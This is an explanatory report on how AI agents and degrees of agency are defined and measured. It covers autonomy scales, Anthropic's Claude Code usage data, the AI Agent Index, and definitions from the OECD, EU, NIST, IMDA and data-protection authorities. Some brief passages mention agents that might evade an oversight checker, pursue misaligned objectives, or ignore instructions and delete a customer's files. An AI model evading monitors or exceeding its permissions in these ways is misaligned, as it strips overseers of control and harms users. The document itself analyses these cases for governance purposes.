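
However, Bengio and colleagues do not rely on everyone giving up agents. One of the main uses they plan for the system is to check the actions that other companies' agents propose and block those that seem too likely to cause harm. They say that to do this, it must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, or the agent might find a way round it. The 2026 theorem covers the Predictor's own honesty but not the safety of agents that include it, which LawZero says it is currently researching.

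## Whether agency is a matter of degree, and how it is measured

A yes-or-no definition of an agent is hard to apply to a coding agent whose user approves every command, or to a credit score that banks nearly always follow. Some researchers avoid the problem by asking how much agency a system has, and in which respects.

### Early scales

Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, reject the idea that agency is a binary property. They name four characteristics that tend to increase it, particularly in combination:

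- **Underspecification:** people give the system a goal without saying how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** the system's output affects the world without a person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** the system behaves as if it were pursuing an objective.
- **Long-term planning:** the system makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period.

By these criteria, a credit-scoring model becomes more agentic when a bank links it to an automatic cut-off, because the same forecasts then have a more direct impact. Chan and colleagues add that recognising a system's agency does not relieve people of responsibility for harm the system causes.

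In the same year, Yonadav Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI defined agentic systems in similar terms. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote their definition, which refers to actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time" and to behaviour that nobody has specified in advance. A payroll program doesn't meet the second condition, because a programmer specified every step. But consistency, duration and the amount left unspecified are all matters of degree, and the definition sets no minimum for any of them.

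### Four dimensions with levels

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions, including this one and Russell and Norvig's, and built a fuller scheme from them in 2025. It has four dimensions, each running from 0 to 5: autonomy, efficacy (the power to affect an environment), goal complexity and generality. They adapted the autonomy levels from the car industry's scale for automated driving. The table paraphrases the levels for every dimension except efficacy, which works differently.

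| Level | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | Has no goal | Cannot do any task |
| 1 | Does one task automatically | Pursues one goal fairly directly | Masters one task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does several tasks, while a person stays ready to take over | Pursues one goal through a more complex series of actions | Masters a family of similar tasks, such as board games |
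| 3 | Does most tasks alone, but needs a person's input for critical decisions | Breaks a goal into subgoals | Works in several fields that require different abilities |
| 4 | Does every task alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Works in most fields of human thought |
| 5 | Does every task without oversight | Also generates its own goals without limit | Does everything human thought can do |

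Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy, their level 5, undesirable unless people can contain the system's effects, limit its capabilities and rely on its aims.

Efficacy combines how much a system can change its environment with how much that environment matters to people. Suppose impact is 1 if minor, 2 if intermediate and 3 if comprehensive. Suppose the environment is 1 if simulated, like a game, 2 if people have to turn the system's output into real effects, and 3 if physical. The levels that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel set out in a grid then follow a simple rule:

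efficacy = impact + environment − 1

A system that can only observe has an efficacy of 0. The rule gives a step of impact the same weight as a step of environment, which produces some odd results. A thermostat has a minor impact on a physical environment, so its efficacy is 1 + 3 − 1 = 3, the same level that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a language model that could operate a web browser. They present the grid as initial guidance and say that the weight of each kind of environment may need to change with the use.

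They also suggest a more exact measure of impact called empowerment, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much a system's actions can influence what it senses later. This is a graded version of Franklin and Graesser's feedback condition, so a payroll program would score close to 0 however much money it moves. Empowerment therefore measures control better than consequences for other people.

### Why the profiles have no single order

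Together, a system's four levels make up what Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call its agentic profile. They scored these three systems, among others:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, the go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo's car scores higher than AlphaGo on all four dimensions, so it is more agentic than AlphaGo whatever weight each dimension gets. ChatGPT-3.5's rank depends on the weights, because it scores lowest of the three on autonomy and highest on generality. If the dimensions count equally, the total scores are 14 for the car, 10 for ChatGPT-3.5 and 7 for AlphaGo.

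Adding the scores is hard to justify anyway, because the levels are only ranks. The scheme doesn't imply that going from one board game to several is as big a step as going from several fields to most of them. Without a total score, the systems form what mathematicians call a partial order, in which some pairs have a definite ranking and others have none. A fourth system, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3. It ranks above AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5, but neither above nor below the car.

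The scores also depend on the rater's judgement. AlphaGo receives the lowest nonzero efficacy score because it cannot change the rules of go. A rater who considered controlling the outcome of nearly every game a comprehensive impact would give it 3.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools or a different deployment can change an agent's profile considerably, even if the underlying model stays the same.

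### How many dimensions there are

When agency is measured on several dimensions instead of one, part of the disagreement becomes about which dimensions to choose. *INSYTE* (Porter, Calinescu and colleagues, 2025) offers a framework for classifying both traditional and agentic AI. The University of York displays it as a diagram with eight axes: underspecification, adaptiveness, breadth and depth of functionality, diversity and dynamism of the environment, and independence from intervention and from oversight. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Wissuchek and Zschech, 2025) also proposes eight dimensions, while Bent's grades cover five dimensions.

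The last two INSYTE axes separate independence from intervention and independence from oversight, which a single autonomy scale usually combines. On a natural reading of the names, a programmer who turns off a coding agent's approval requests but reads every command as it runs gives the agent a lot of independence from intervention and very little from oversight. If the programmer goes home, the agent's independence from oversight increases. An autonomy scale based only on approvals would give both situations the same level.

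Measuring more dimensions of agency describes a system better but makes it harder to compare with others, because any two systems are more likely to each score higher than the other on at least one dimension. A regulator deciding which systems need a licence will still have to choose some dimensions and set a threshold on each.

### The case for a difference in kind

Scales can also obscure a sharp difference between a single call to a language model and an action loop. A single call cannot respond to the effects of its output, whereas in a loop each output can depend on the result of the last action. The shop's agent could offer store credit for the kettle only because the error message came back to the model. A better model would write a better reply, but a single call still could not find out that the refund had failed. On this view, adding a second pass gives the system a new ability,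 so *From Question Answering to Task Completion* excludes single calls from its definition of an agent.

Defenders of degrees can reply that loops differ enormously. One may end after two passes, use only a web search and ask permission each time, while another may run for hours with full control of a computer. There are also intermediate designs on the way to a loop. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, reproduce a scale with six levels from LangChain, which makes software for building agents:

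0. Ordinary code makes every decision.
1. The code calls a language model once.
2. The model produces output at several steps, but a person has fixed the steps.
3. The model chooses one action from a list that a person has written.
4. The model makes a series of such choices.
5. The model makes a series of choices with no fixed limit on the actions available.

Systems seem to gain the ability to respond to results between levels 3 and 4, since a system that makes only one choice has no later choice to adjust. The other steps on the scale concern how much the programmer leaves the system to decide.

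The two views are compatible. A system either can or cannot use the results of its actions to choose the next one, but systems that can do so vary in other respects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also combine degrees with a minimum, because they hold that something without a goal, or without any influence on an environment, is not an agent. Their minimum is less demanding than this feedback loop, however. Their examples include ChatGPT-3.5, though they hedge by calling the examples agents or "proto-agents".

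The disagreement is therefore about where to set the minimum. The loop is a good choice for language-model systems because an engineer can check for it in the code. But its presence shows very little about how independently a system works, which researchers have tried to measure in several ways.

### Measuring autonomy in use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines what people let agents do, defining an agent as an AI system with tools that allow it to take actions. The researchers studied sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which they could follow from start to finish. They also studied 998,481 tool calls from customers' own software, which reaches Claude models through a public interface. They could see these calls only individually and could not tell which belonged to the same task.

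For Claude Code, the researchers measured the length of each turn, from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was gradual, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. The researchers infer that users' growing trust and ambition partly caused the rise, and that the models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them.

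Turn length is how long an agent works without stopping, and Anthropic acknowledges that it is an imperfect measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same job in a shorter turn, so it seems less autonomous. A programmer may also be watching every step of a long turn. Anthropic compares its figures with an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But METR's figure measures how difficult the work is for people, and the model might do five hours of human work in twenty minutes.

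Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. On a scale that counted only approvals, experienced users would appear to have given up control. The interruptions suggest that many of them had instead moved from approving each action to watching and stepping in, a distinction that INSYTE's last two axes allow for. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

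The agent's own behaviour affects these figures too. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of cases). Anthropic concludes that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice.

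The researchers had Claude rate the customers' tool calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, then averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Automatically sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory scored 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a system could do.

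Claude also classified 73 per cent of the calls as having a human involved in some way and 0.8 per cent as irreversible. The 73 per cent figure is probably too high, because manual checks found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. But the figure could also miss some involvement, because a customer may review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it.

Sampling calls instead of agents also affects the result. Suppose nine agents each make one call with a person's approval, and a tenth makes 91 calls without approval. Then 90 per cent of the agents are supervised, but only 9 per cent of the calls are. Anthropic warns that its sample over-represents work with many calls in a row, such as software engineering, which made up nearly half of the total.

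### Scoring autonomy from the code

Cihon and colleagues propose measuring an agent's autonomy by reading its source code instead of watching it work, which costs less and avoids the danger of running an unsafe system. They tried the method on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for making agents. AutoGen's settings determine much of what an application may do. Three researchers scored each application as lower, middle or higher in autonomy on five attributes. The table covers four of these attributes and gives the raters' agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

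| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Applications rated "higher" | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 8 of 10 | 0.30 |
| Environment | Sealed-off area with limited access | Internet and the user's machine | 7 of 10 | 0.60 |
| Order of steps | Fixed in advance | Flexible, with no set end | 3 of 10 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 7 of 10 | 0.65 |

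Raters' agreement on the fifth attribute, how easily people can observe what the system is doing, was 0.47. Overall agreement was 0.64, which the paper calls substantial. But the raters agreed least about which actions an application could take, and that may matter most for safety. These actions were hard to rate because developers can add their own tools that do not appear in AutoGen's settings.

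These scores also do not produce a single ranking. GPT-Academic, an application that always consulted its user, had the highest level for actions, environment and order of steps, while AutoTx, which never consulted its user, had only the middle level for those three.

Code inspection shows what a developer has allowed, but it can miss how the system works in practice. In AutoGen, an agent set to "always" ask for human input may still continue after a delay if the developer has given it an automatic reply. An application may also have one agent that talks to the user while several others work without human input. Cihon and colleagues also ask whether an agent that seeks approval after trying several search tools is more autonomous than one that seeks it after every mouse click, which their levels cannot answer. The answer probably depends on what the agent can do between requests.

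The method also requires access to the code. In the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues found that 23 of the 30 products they covered were fully closed, so an outside researcher could not use the method on them.

### What the AI Agent Index counts

The index uses these scales to set a yes-or-no test. A product must reach a minimum level of autonomy, goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality. Staufer and colleagues based these criteria on earlier work by Chan and colleagues, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Feng and colleagues. The test of goal complexity included the requirement of three tool calls, and the test of interaction included the ability to change things on a computer. Generality meant coping with vague instructions and new tasks.

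For autonomy, they required at least level 3 on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which they said corresponds to level 2 on Feng's. The two levels match only loosely, because Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's describes a system that does most tasks alone but needs a person for critical decisions, while Feng's describes a user and an agent planning and working together. A product could easily meet Feng's description without meeting Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's.

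To pass the screening for importance, a product needed, for example, 10,000 searches or a developer worth at least $1 billion. The 30 products that qualified were 12 chat applications with tools, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 platforms on which businesses build agents.

Autonomy varied by type of agent on Feng's five-level scale. Chat assistants that wait for the user after each turn were at levels 1 to 3, while browser agents were at 4 or 5. Two of the browser agents gave users no easy way to step in once a task had started. On the business platforms, people closely directed an agent's design, but the finished agent often ran at levels 3 to 5, started by an event such as a new email. ChatGPT Agent ranged from answering questions at level 1 to acting on websites at level 4, and Staufer and colleagues worry that users may not realise when a request will have real consequences.

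The index's compilers relied on public documents and developers' corrections and did not test the products, so the index is best at showing what developers disclose. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety, and no documented way to stop 4 of the 30 agents, but undocumented safeguards may still exist. The index also cannot show how closely customers supervise these products.

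Different rules would have given a different total. Staufer and colleagues say that the business platforms typically let customers build workflows with agentic actions at some of the steps. Under Anthropic's 2024 distinction, many of the systems customers build might count as workflows rather than agents, and excluding all of these platforms would leave the index with 17 entries. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (2025), which covered the end of 2024, used Chan's four characteristics and let its compilers include some systems that did not strictly fit. The difference between the two editions' totals is therefore a poor measure of how fast the number of agents is growing.

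### How many developers use agents

The same problem affects surveys. The *Developer Survey 2025* from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked whether people used AI agents at work. It defined these as autonomous software that "can operate" with little or no direct human intervention. Of 31,877 respondents, 14.1 per cent used agents daily, 9 per cent weekly and 7.8 per cent less often, a total of 30.9 per cent. Another 13.8 per cent said they used AI only as a "copilot" or to complete lines of code.

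With other definitions, the same survey gives very different totals:

| What counts as using an agent | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Using software that can run with little or no human intervention | 31% |
| The same, plus using AI only as a copilot or for code completion | 45% |
| Using any AI tool for development | 79% |

The third row comes from a separate question with slightly more respondents. It is roughly the total the perceive-and-act definition would give, though also counting ordinary programs would raise it.

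Stack Overflow surveyed 1,100 people for *Agents on a leash* (2026) and found that the share who used agents had risen to 59 per cent by late April 2026, while daily use had risen from 14 to 37 per cent. Use clearly rose, but the size of the increase is less certain because the second sample was much smaller. Neither survey used a random sample, and Our World in Data notes that frequent visitors to Stack Overflow are more likely to see the site's annual survey.

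In the 2026 survey, 63 per cent of respondents rarely or never let agents run entirely by themselves, and 60 per cent blocked them from making system changes without approval. Only 6 per cent chose the answer option, reprinted by traeai, for letting agents work for long periods "without my intervention". The 2025 definition says "can operate", and a coding agent that waits for approval can usually run without it if the user changes a setting. If the definition is instead read as describing how people actually use a system, most of these respondents were not using agents.

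## How standards bodies, governments and regulators define AI agents

The wording of a law can decide which companies have duties, but so far officials have mostly described AI agents in guidance, working papers and requests for comment, none of which is binding. In *Mind the Gap*, Marcel Osmond and Thomas Jego surveyed eleven texts and found no widely adopted, binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations. A 1999 US model law defines an "electronic agent", but that term covers any program that places an order unattended.

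### The OECD's definition and its count of features

The OECD's February 2026 working paper, *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, is one of the most systematic attempts to define AI agents. It describes them as systems that "perceive and act on their environment with a degree of autonomy", use tools as needed to achieve specific goals, and adapt to changing inputs and contexts. This combines the two rival definitions and adds goals, tools and adaptation. A coding agent meets every part of it. A thermostat clearly fails only the requirement to adapt to changing contexts, because "a degree of autonomy" sets no minimum and a system that needs no tools can presumably do without them.

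The OECD's staff compared 18 sources with the organisation's own definition of an AI system to find out what existing definitions had in common. According to PPC Land, all 18 mention objectives and outputs, usually actions, and autonomy is also prevalent. Influence on the environment, adaptiveness and inference are common, though many sources only imply inference. Only 4 mention data or input.

The low figure for input is surprising, since input is half of the perceive-and-act definition. Most writers probably take it for granted, because a language model does nothing without a prompt. But a definition that leaves out input also leaves out the return of results to the system, which the action loop depends on. The comparison has no category for tool use, because the OECD's definition of an AI system does not mention tools, so the count cannot show how many sources describe tools as essential.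 The OECD did include tools in its own description of agents.

The paper separates autonomy from agency, which involves forming goals independently, reasoning over the long term and adapting strategy. An AI agent in the OECD's sense therefore does not need much agency. For example, a coding agent meets the definition even though a programmer supplies its goal. The distinction is consistent, but many readers will assume that an agent must have agency.

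### What "varying levels of autonomy" means in EU law

The definition of an AI system in Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act closely follows the OECD's. In 2023 the OECD stopped requiring that people define a system's objectives, and the Act likewise accepts "explicit or implicit objectives". Under the Act, an AI system runs on a machine, operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. It infers from its input how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments. This definition covers all AI systems, but it is already close to Russell and Norvig's definition of an agent because it refers to input, output and an environment.

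Recital 12, part of the EU AI Act's explanatory preamble, says that AI systems have "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" and some ability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this as excluding only systems designed to work solely under full manual control. A system whose inputs people provide by hand is still independent enough if it generates the output without a person controlling or exactly specifying it.

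Suppose a bank employee types an applicant's income, debts and missed payments into a program, which returns a credit score. The program fails the autonomy definition because the employee starts every calculation and a loan officer decides on every loan. It still has enough autonomy for the AI Act, because no person chooses the score. A chatbot without tools also has enough, because the user writes only the prompt.

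This reading makes sense given the Act's purpose. If typed input took a system outside the law, a company could avoid its duties by paying someone to type. But the test then excludes very little. On a natural reading, even a payroll program and a pocket calculator have the required independence, because both work out results that nobody specified in advance.

The requirement that a system infer how to generate its outputs excludes more ordinary software. Recital 12 leaves out systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The Commission's examples of software outside the definition include ordinary spreadsheets, databases that filter customers by their purchases, and chess programs that search for moves using hand-written scoring rules. A payroll program and a thermostat with one fixed rule are presumably outside it too. It is less clear whether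 credit scoring is. Banks have long used logistic regression to score borrowers, and the Commission seems to treat some uses of such long-established methods as basic data processing, but the Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses.

The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act consider human involvement when classifying a system's outputs. If recruitment software suggests a candidate and a person evaluates the suggestion, the output is a recommendation. If other software applies the suggestion automatically, the output is a decision. The Court of Justice of the EU used "decision" more broadly in the SCHUFA case, so a credit score could be both a prediction under the AI Act and a decision under the GDPR.

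### The Commission's answer on AI agents

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, on its help site for the Act, reports broad agreement that an AI agent must be able to receive and process input from its environment. Based on that processing, the agent must also be able to carry out actions that may affect the environment, such as a function call (also known as a tool call). This is essentially the perceive-and-act definition with processing in between, and it does not mention autonomy.

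The European Commission says that "AI agent" has no legal definition and that agents are not a separate category under the EU AI Act. It still considers them covered, because the Act's definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose AI model are broad enough to include them. An agent typically contains a general-purpose model and has an interface, which makes it an AI system. The Act's ban on harmful manipulation therefore applies to agents. Since August 2026, its transparency rules have applied to agents that interact with people or generate content. Agents that count as high-risk systems will face further requirements from December 2027 or August 2028.

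The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk, which brings stricter duties. It says that the model's level of autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. A developer may therefore face extra duties because its model works well in agents, even though the Act does not define "agent".

The Commission describes its thinking on agents as "only preliminary", and its 2025 report on Europe's agentic AI industry gives a quite different account. The report, as quoted in *Mind the Gap*, says that agentic AI can "set goals, plan, and execute tasks with minimal human intervention". It also calls agentic AI a multi-agent system in which each agent performs a subtask. A single coding agent that works on a programmer's request meets the help site's description of an agent but falls outside the report's description of agentic AI.

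### The United States and Singapore

The American wording is closer to an engineer's description. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) describes an AI agent system as one or more generative models combined with "scaffolding software", which supplies tools and lets the system act in various ways at its own discretion. NIST adds that such systems can plan and act autonomously in ways that affect the real world, and that people can deploy them with little or no oversight. The description covers a system's capabilities and doesn't require people to use it without oversight, so a coding agent that asks before each command still qualifies.

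The coding agent is the only one of the five machines that clearly fits. A thermostat, a payroll program and a typical credit-scoring model contain no generative model, and a chatbot without tools lacks the scaffolding NIST describes. NIST also says it does not want general comments on chatbots that are not "orchestrated to act autonomously". It further limits the request to systems that can make lasting changes outside themselves. A research assistant that only reads web pages could therefore meet NIST's definition but fall outside the request.

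NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026) uses a much looser description, "agents capable of autonomous actions." It aims for agents that work securely on behalf of users, which returns to the everyday sense of an agent as someone's representative.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) states in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that use agents, that "there is no consensus on what defines an agent". According to IMDA, agents usually plan and act with some independence, over several steps, to achieve a goal set by a user. IMDA notes that some agents follow deterministic rules, but it limits its guidance to those built on language models. It describes a simple language-model application as having a model, instructions and memory, and an agent as also having planning, tools and protocols for communicating with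 tools and other agents.

The framework separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy. The action-space is the range of actions an agent may take, which depends on which systems its tools can reach and whether it can change data or only read it. Autonomy is how far the agent can decide when and how to act. A coding agent that plans its own search through files it cannot edit has a lot of autonomy but a small action-space. An agent that follows a fixed checklist has little autonomy, but its action-space is still dangerous if it can delete a live database.

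IMDA's definition of autonomy also helps answer the payroll objection. It considers both how closely people are involved and whether the agent follows a detailed procedure or uses its own judgement. A payroll program that starts itself but follows a detailed procedure therefore has little autonomy overall. IMDA divides human involvement into four levels, based on the user roles proposed by Feng and colleagues.

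IMDA updated the framework in May 2026. A summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), reports that the new version adds case studies and advice on multi-agent systems, agents supplied by other companies, and people's tendency to trust automated systems too much.

### Data protection authorities

Data protection authorities have to establish who is responsible when software handles personal data, and their definitions of agents vary widely. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has one of the broadest. Darous quotes its description of an agent as software or a system that can carry out tasks "with varying levels of sophistication and autonomy", which would include a payroll program. The ICO uses "agentic AI" more narrowly, to mean the result of combining large language models or other foundation models with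 tools.

The ICO's *Data protection and privacy risks*, part of its report on agentic AI, also warns that despite the language of "agency" and "agents", these systems will not be conscious. The warning appears under a heading about human responsibility. An organisation that heeded this warning would not argue, as Air Canada did, that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees how EU institutions use personal data. Its annual review of technology trends, *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025), describes AI agents as single systems that can perform certain tasks autonomously. In a passage that Darous quotes, the report says agentic AI "goes further by coordinating multiple agents". According to the summary in *Mind the Gap*, the EDPS describes agentic AI as pursuing broad goals rather than isolated tasks, without step-by-step human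 instructions. It can also plan, use outside tools and keep a persistent memory.

Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes an AI agent in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026) as an AI system that "uses language models to meet a goal". This definition does not require tools, autonomy or any effect on the outside world. Taken literally, it includes a chatbot without tools and a script that summarises overnight emails, but excludes AlphaGo, which contains no language model. It identifies the products that the 71-page document discusses, but would be a poor test for classifying systems in general.

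In an overview for France's CNIL, Darous describes a modern AI agent as a system in which a language model receives a request, plans how to meet it, acts through tools and observes the results. Darous concludes that a system's agentic properties seem to come from its ability to act and change the state of its environment, and quotes the French research institute Inria, which says that "autonomy in action (rather than merely access to information)" characterises agentic AI. By Inria's standard, a chatbot that can only search the web is not agentic. This is harder to explain because people use the older term "conversational agent" for even the simplest chatbots.

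### What the official texts have in common

The table compares these descriptions with those in ISO/IEC 22989 and two government guides that *Mind the Gap* quotes. New Zealand's July 2025 guide describes agentic AI as performing tasks autonomously for a user "by designing its workflow and using available tools". The New South Wales guide, from October 2025, describes agents as able to "perceive, plan, reason, decide, learn and act autonomously". In the table, "no" means that the descriptions quoted or summarised here do not mention the feature.

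| Text | Perceiving | Acting | Goals | Autonomy | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, on AI agents | Yes | Yes | Yes | A degree | As needed |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Automated" | No |
| European Commission, answer on agents | Yes | Yes | No | No | As an example |
| NIST, January 2026 | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| IMDA | No | Yes | Yes | Some degree | Yes |
| ICO, on agents | No | Yes | No | Varying levels | No |
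| EDPS, on agentic AI | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AEPD | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Darous, for CNIL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Varies | Yes |
| New Zealand, on agentic AI | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| New South Wales | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ten of the eleven definitions mention acting, but only five mention perceiving, which fits the OECD's finding that few definitions refer to input. Most mention autonomy, but none sets a minimum level that an inspector could check. Phrases such as "a degree", "some degree" and "varying levels" cover both an agent that asks permission for everything and one that never asks. ISO/IEC's 2022 definition does not mention tool use, but most of the later texts do.

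Few of the descriptions mention that the system receives the results of its actions. Darous's does so explicitly, and the OECD's implies it by referring to adapting to changing inputs. NIST's wording could also cover a system that chooses one action, carries it out and stops.

All the bodies in the table would probably call a coding agent that runs unattended an AI agent, though the EDPS would not call it agentic AI if it worked alone. The differences between the definitions matter much more for a chatbot without tools, which meets the AEPD's definition but not NIST's, and for a payroll program, which meets the ICO's description of an agent but none of the definitions that require a language model.

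### Whether agentic AI means several agents

Official bodies also disagree about whether "AI agent" and "agentic AI" mean different things. The OECD says the terms are not interchangeable and that agentic AI generally means several co-ordinated agents that break down tasks, delegate them and pursue complex goals over long periods with minimal human supervision. In its answer, the Commission says only that people "sometimes" use the term this way. NIST treats the two terms as synonyms. The AEPD says an agentic system has "one or more" agents. According to Darous, CIANum, a French advisory council on AI and digital policy, defines both the same way and recommends the term "agentic AI".

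AI systems often have some of the features that the OECD groups together but not others. A single coding agent can work all night in a large and unfamiliar project without delegating anything. Conversely, several co-ordinated agents can do work that is neither long nor open-ended. In the "sequential" design that IMDA describes, each agent uses the previous one's output, and three agents arranged this way might summarise a report, translate it and correct the spelling in under a minute.

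Osmond and Jego object that the number of agents is the wrong thing to count. One model in an action loop, with permission to change a live database, can do more damage than a group of models that only exchange messages. They are right about what makes a system dangerous, but having several agents does create risks of its own. In IMDA's example, one agent invents an inventory figure, and other agents that rely on it order far too much or too little stock. The term "multi-agent system" already describes such an arrangement clearly, so regulators do not need "agentic AI" to mean the same thing.

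### Osmond and Jego's four criticisms

Osmond and Jego think official definitions have more serious faults than inconsistency. They say official texts count agents, describe software in words for human thought, treat autonomy as a scale, and confuse stored text with learning. They argue that the resulting rules cover systems that pose no special risk but not developers' decisions about tools, permissions and access to data.

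The New South Wales guide says that agents adapt "continuously through learning", but in most agents only the saved notes and messages change, not the model's parameters. *Mind the Gap* infers that a regulator who required new checks whenever an agent "learned" would be responding to a change that had not happened. However, an agent that saves a wrong instruction may act on it in every later task. Saving the instruction changes the system even though the model stays the same, so the system's behaviour may need checking again.

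Regulators have good reason to distinguish levels of autonomy, for example between an agent that needs approval before deleting files and one that does not. One objection to such scales is that a system becomes an agent when developers put a model in a loop with tools, not when people supervise it less. The loop does make a difference in kind, but agents that run the same loop can still differ in autonomy.

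The criticism of human vocabulary leads Osmond and Jego into a contradiction. They dismiss the ICO's worry that an agent's purposes may be too wide, arguing that the system's instructions and tools strictly limit what it can do. Yet they also criticise a proposal by Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi for agents that check whether their actions would break a treaty, objecting that asking a language model to police itself is only "advanced prompt engineering" and not a structural constraint. The second position is sounder, because a model cannot use a tool it does not have but may fail to follow an instruction. NIST lists as a security risk that models may pursue misaligned objectives even when nobody has tampered with them.

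Some of the survey was also out of date when it appeared. *Mind the Gap* is dated 31 March 2026, but it judges NIST by a general framework from 2023 and Singapore by one from 2020, although both had published texts specifically about agents that January. In its text, NIST names the scaffolding and tools that Osmond and Jego consider essential, and asks how developers can restrict an agent's access to its environment. Singapore's IMDA distinguishes permission to read data from permission to change it, and sealed-off tools from those that can reach outside systems.

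Osmond and Jego blame the faults on lawyers and civil servants drafting without enough help from engineers. This cannot be the whole explanation. PPC Land reports that contributors to the OECD's February paper included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook behind the perceive-and-act definition, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. The paper still uses levels of autonomy and reserves "agentic AI" mainly for systems of several agents.

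Osmond and Jego's proposed definition has some of the same faults. They describe an agentic system as "perceiving context, planning, and executing" actions, although they criticise other texts for such words. How much human intervention counts as "minimal human intervention" is a matter of degree, and their definition never mentions the loop. It also requires the system to operate "within prescribed instructions and guardrails". Under a literal reading, an agent that ignored its instructions and deleted a customer's files would no longer be an agentic system, even though a regulator would then want to investigate it.

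### Whether neutral wording leaves a gap

The EU's AI Act is binding but does not define agents. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that this omission was deliberate. If so, legislators do not have to rewrite a definition whenever designs change. On this account, the legal duties that apply to an agent depend on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect.

The shop's agent that gave a customer store credit for a damaged kettle must comply with transparency rules because it talks to customers, and with data protection rules because it reads their orders. If the shop used it to help decide who could buy on credit, it could become a high-risk system with many more duties. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk because it affects who gets a job. Adding a definition of "agent" to the Act would change none of these results, and a narrow one might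 give companies a reason to design products that fall just outside it.

Osmond and Jego also argue that the Act cannot assign responsibility when one company builds a model and another adds a loop and tools. They treat the "provider" as the maker of the underlying model and the "deployer" as the company that uses it. But the Act has separate duties for providers of models and providers of systems, so a company that turns someone else's model into an agent may become the provider of the new system, with its own duties. Disputes will still arise over who caused a particular failure.

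Their point about "intended purpose" is stronger. Many of the Act's duties depend on what a provider intends its system to be used for, and nobody can list in advance every step that a general-purpose agent might take. *AI Agents Under EU Law* concludes that if a high-risk agent's behaviour drifts during use in ways that nobody can trace, its provider cannot currently meet the Act's essential requirements. The Act still covers such an agent, but the provider cannot produce the required evidence.

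The gap is therefore mainly in guidance. By early 2026 the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically about agents, their use of tools or changes in their behaviour while they run, and most of the technical standards meant to support the Act were still drafts. Providers need to know which actions to record, where to enforce permissions and when a changed agent counts as a new system, and a better definition of "agent" would not answer any of these questions. *AI Agents Under EU Law* recommends that providers start by listing an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people.

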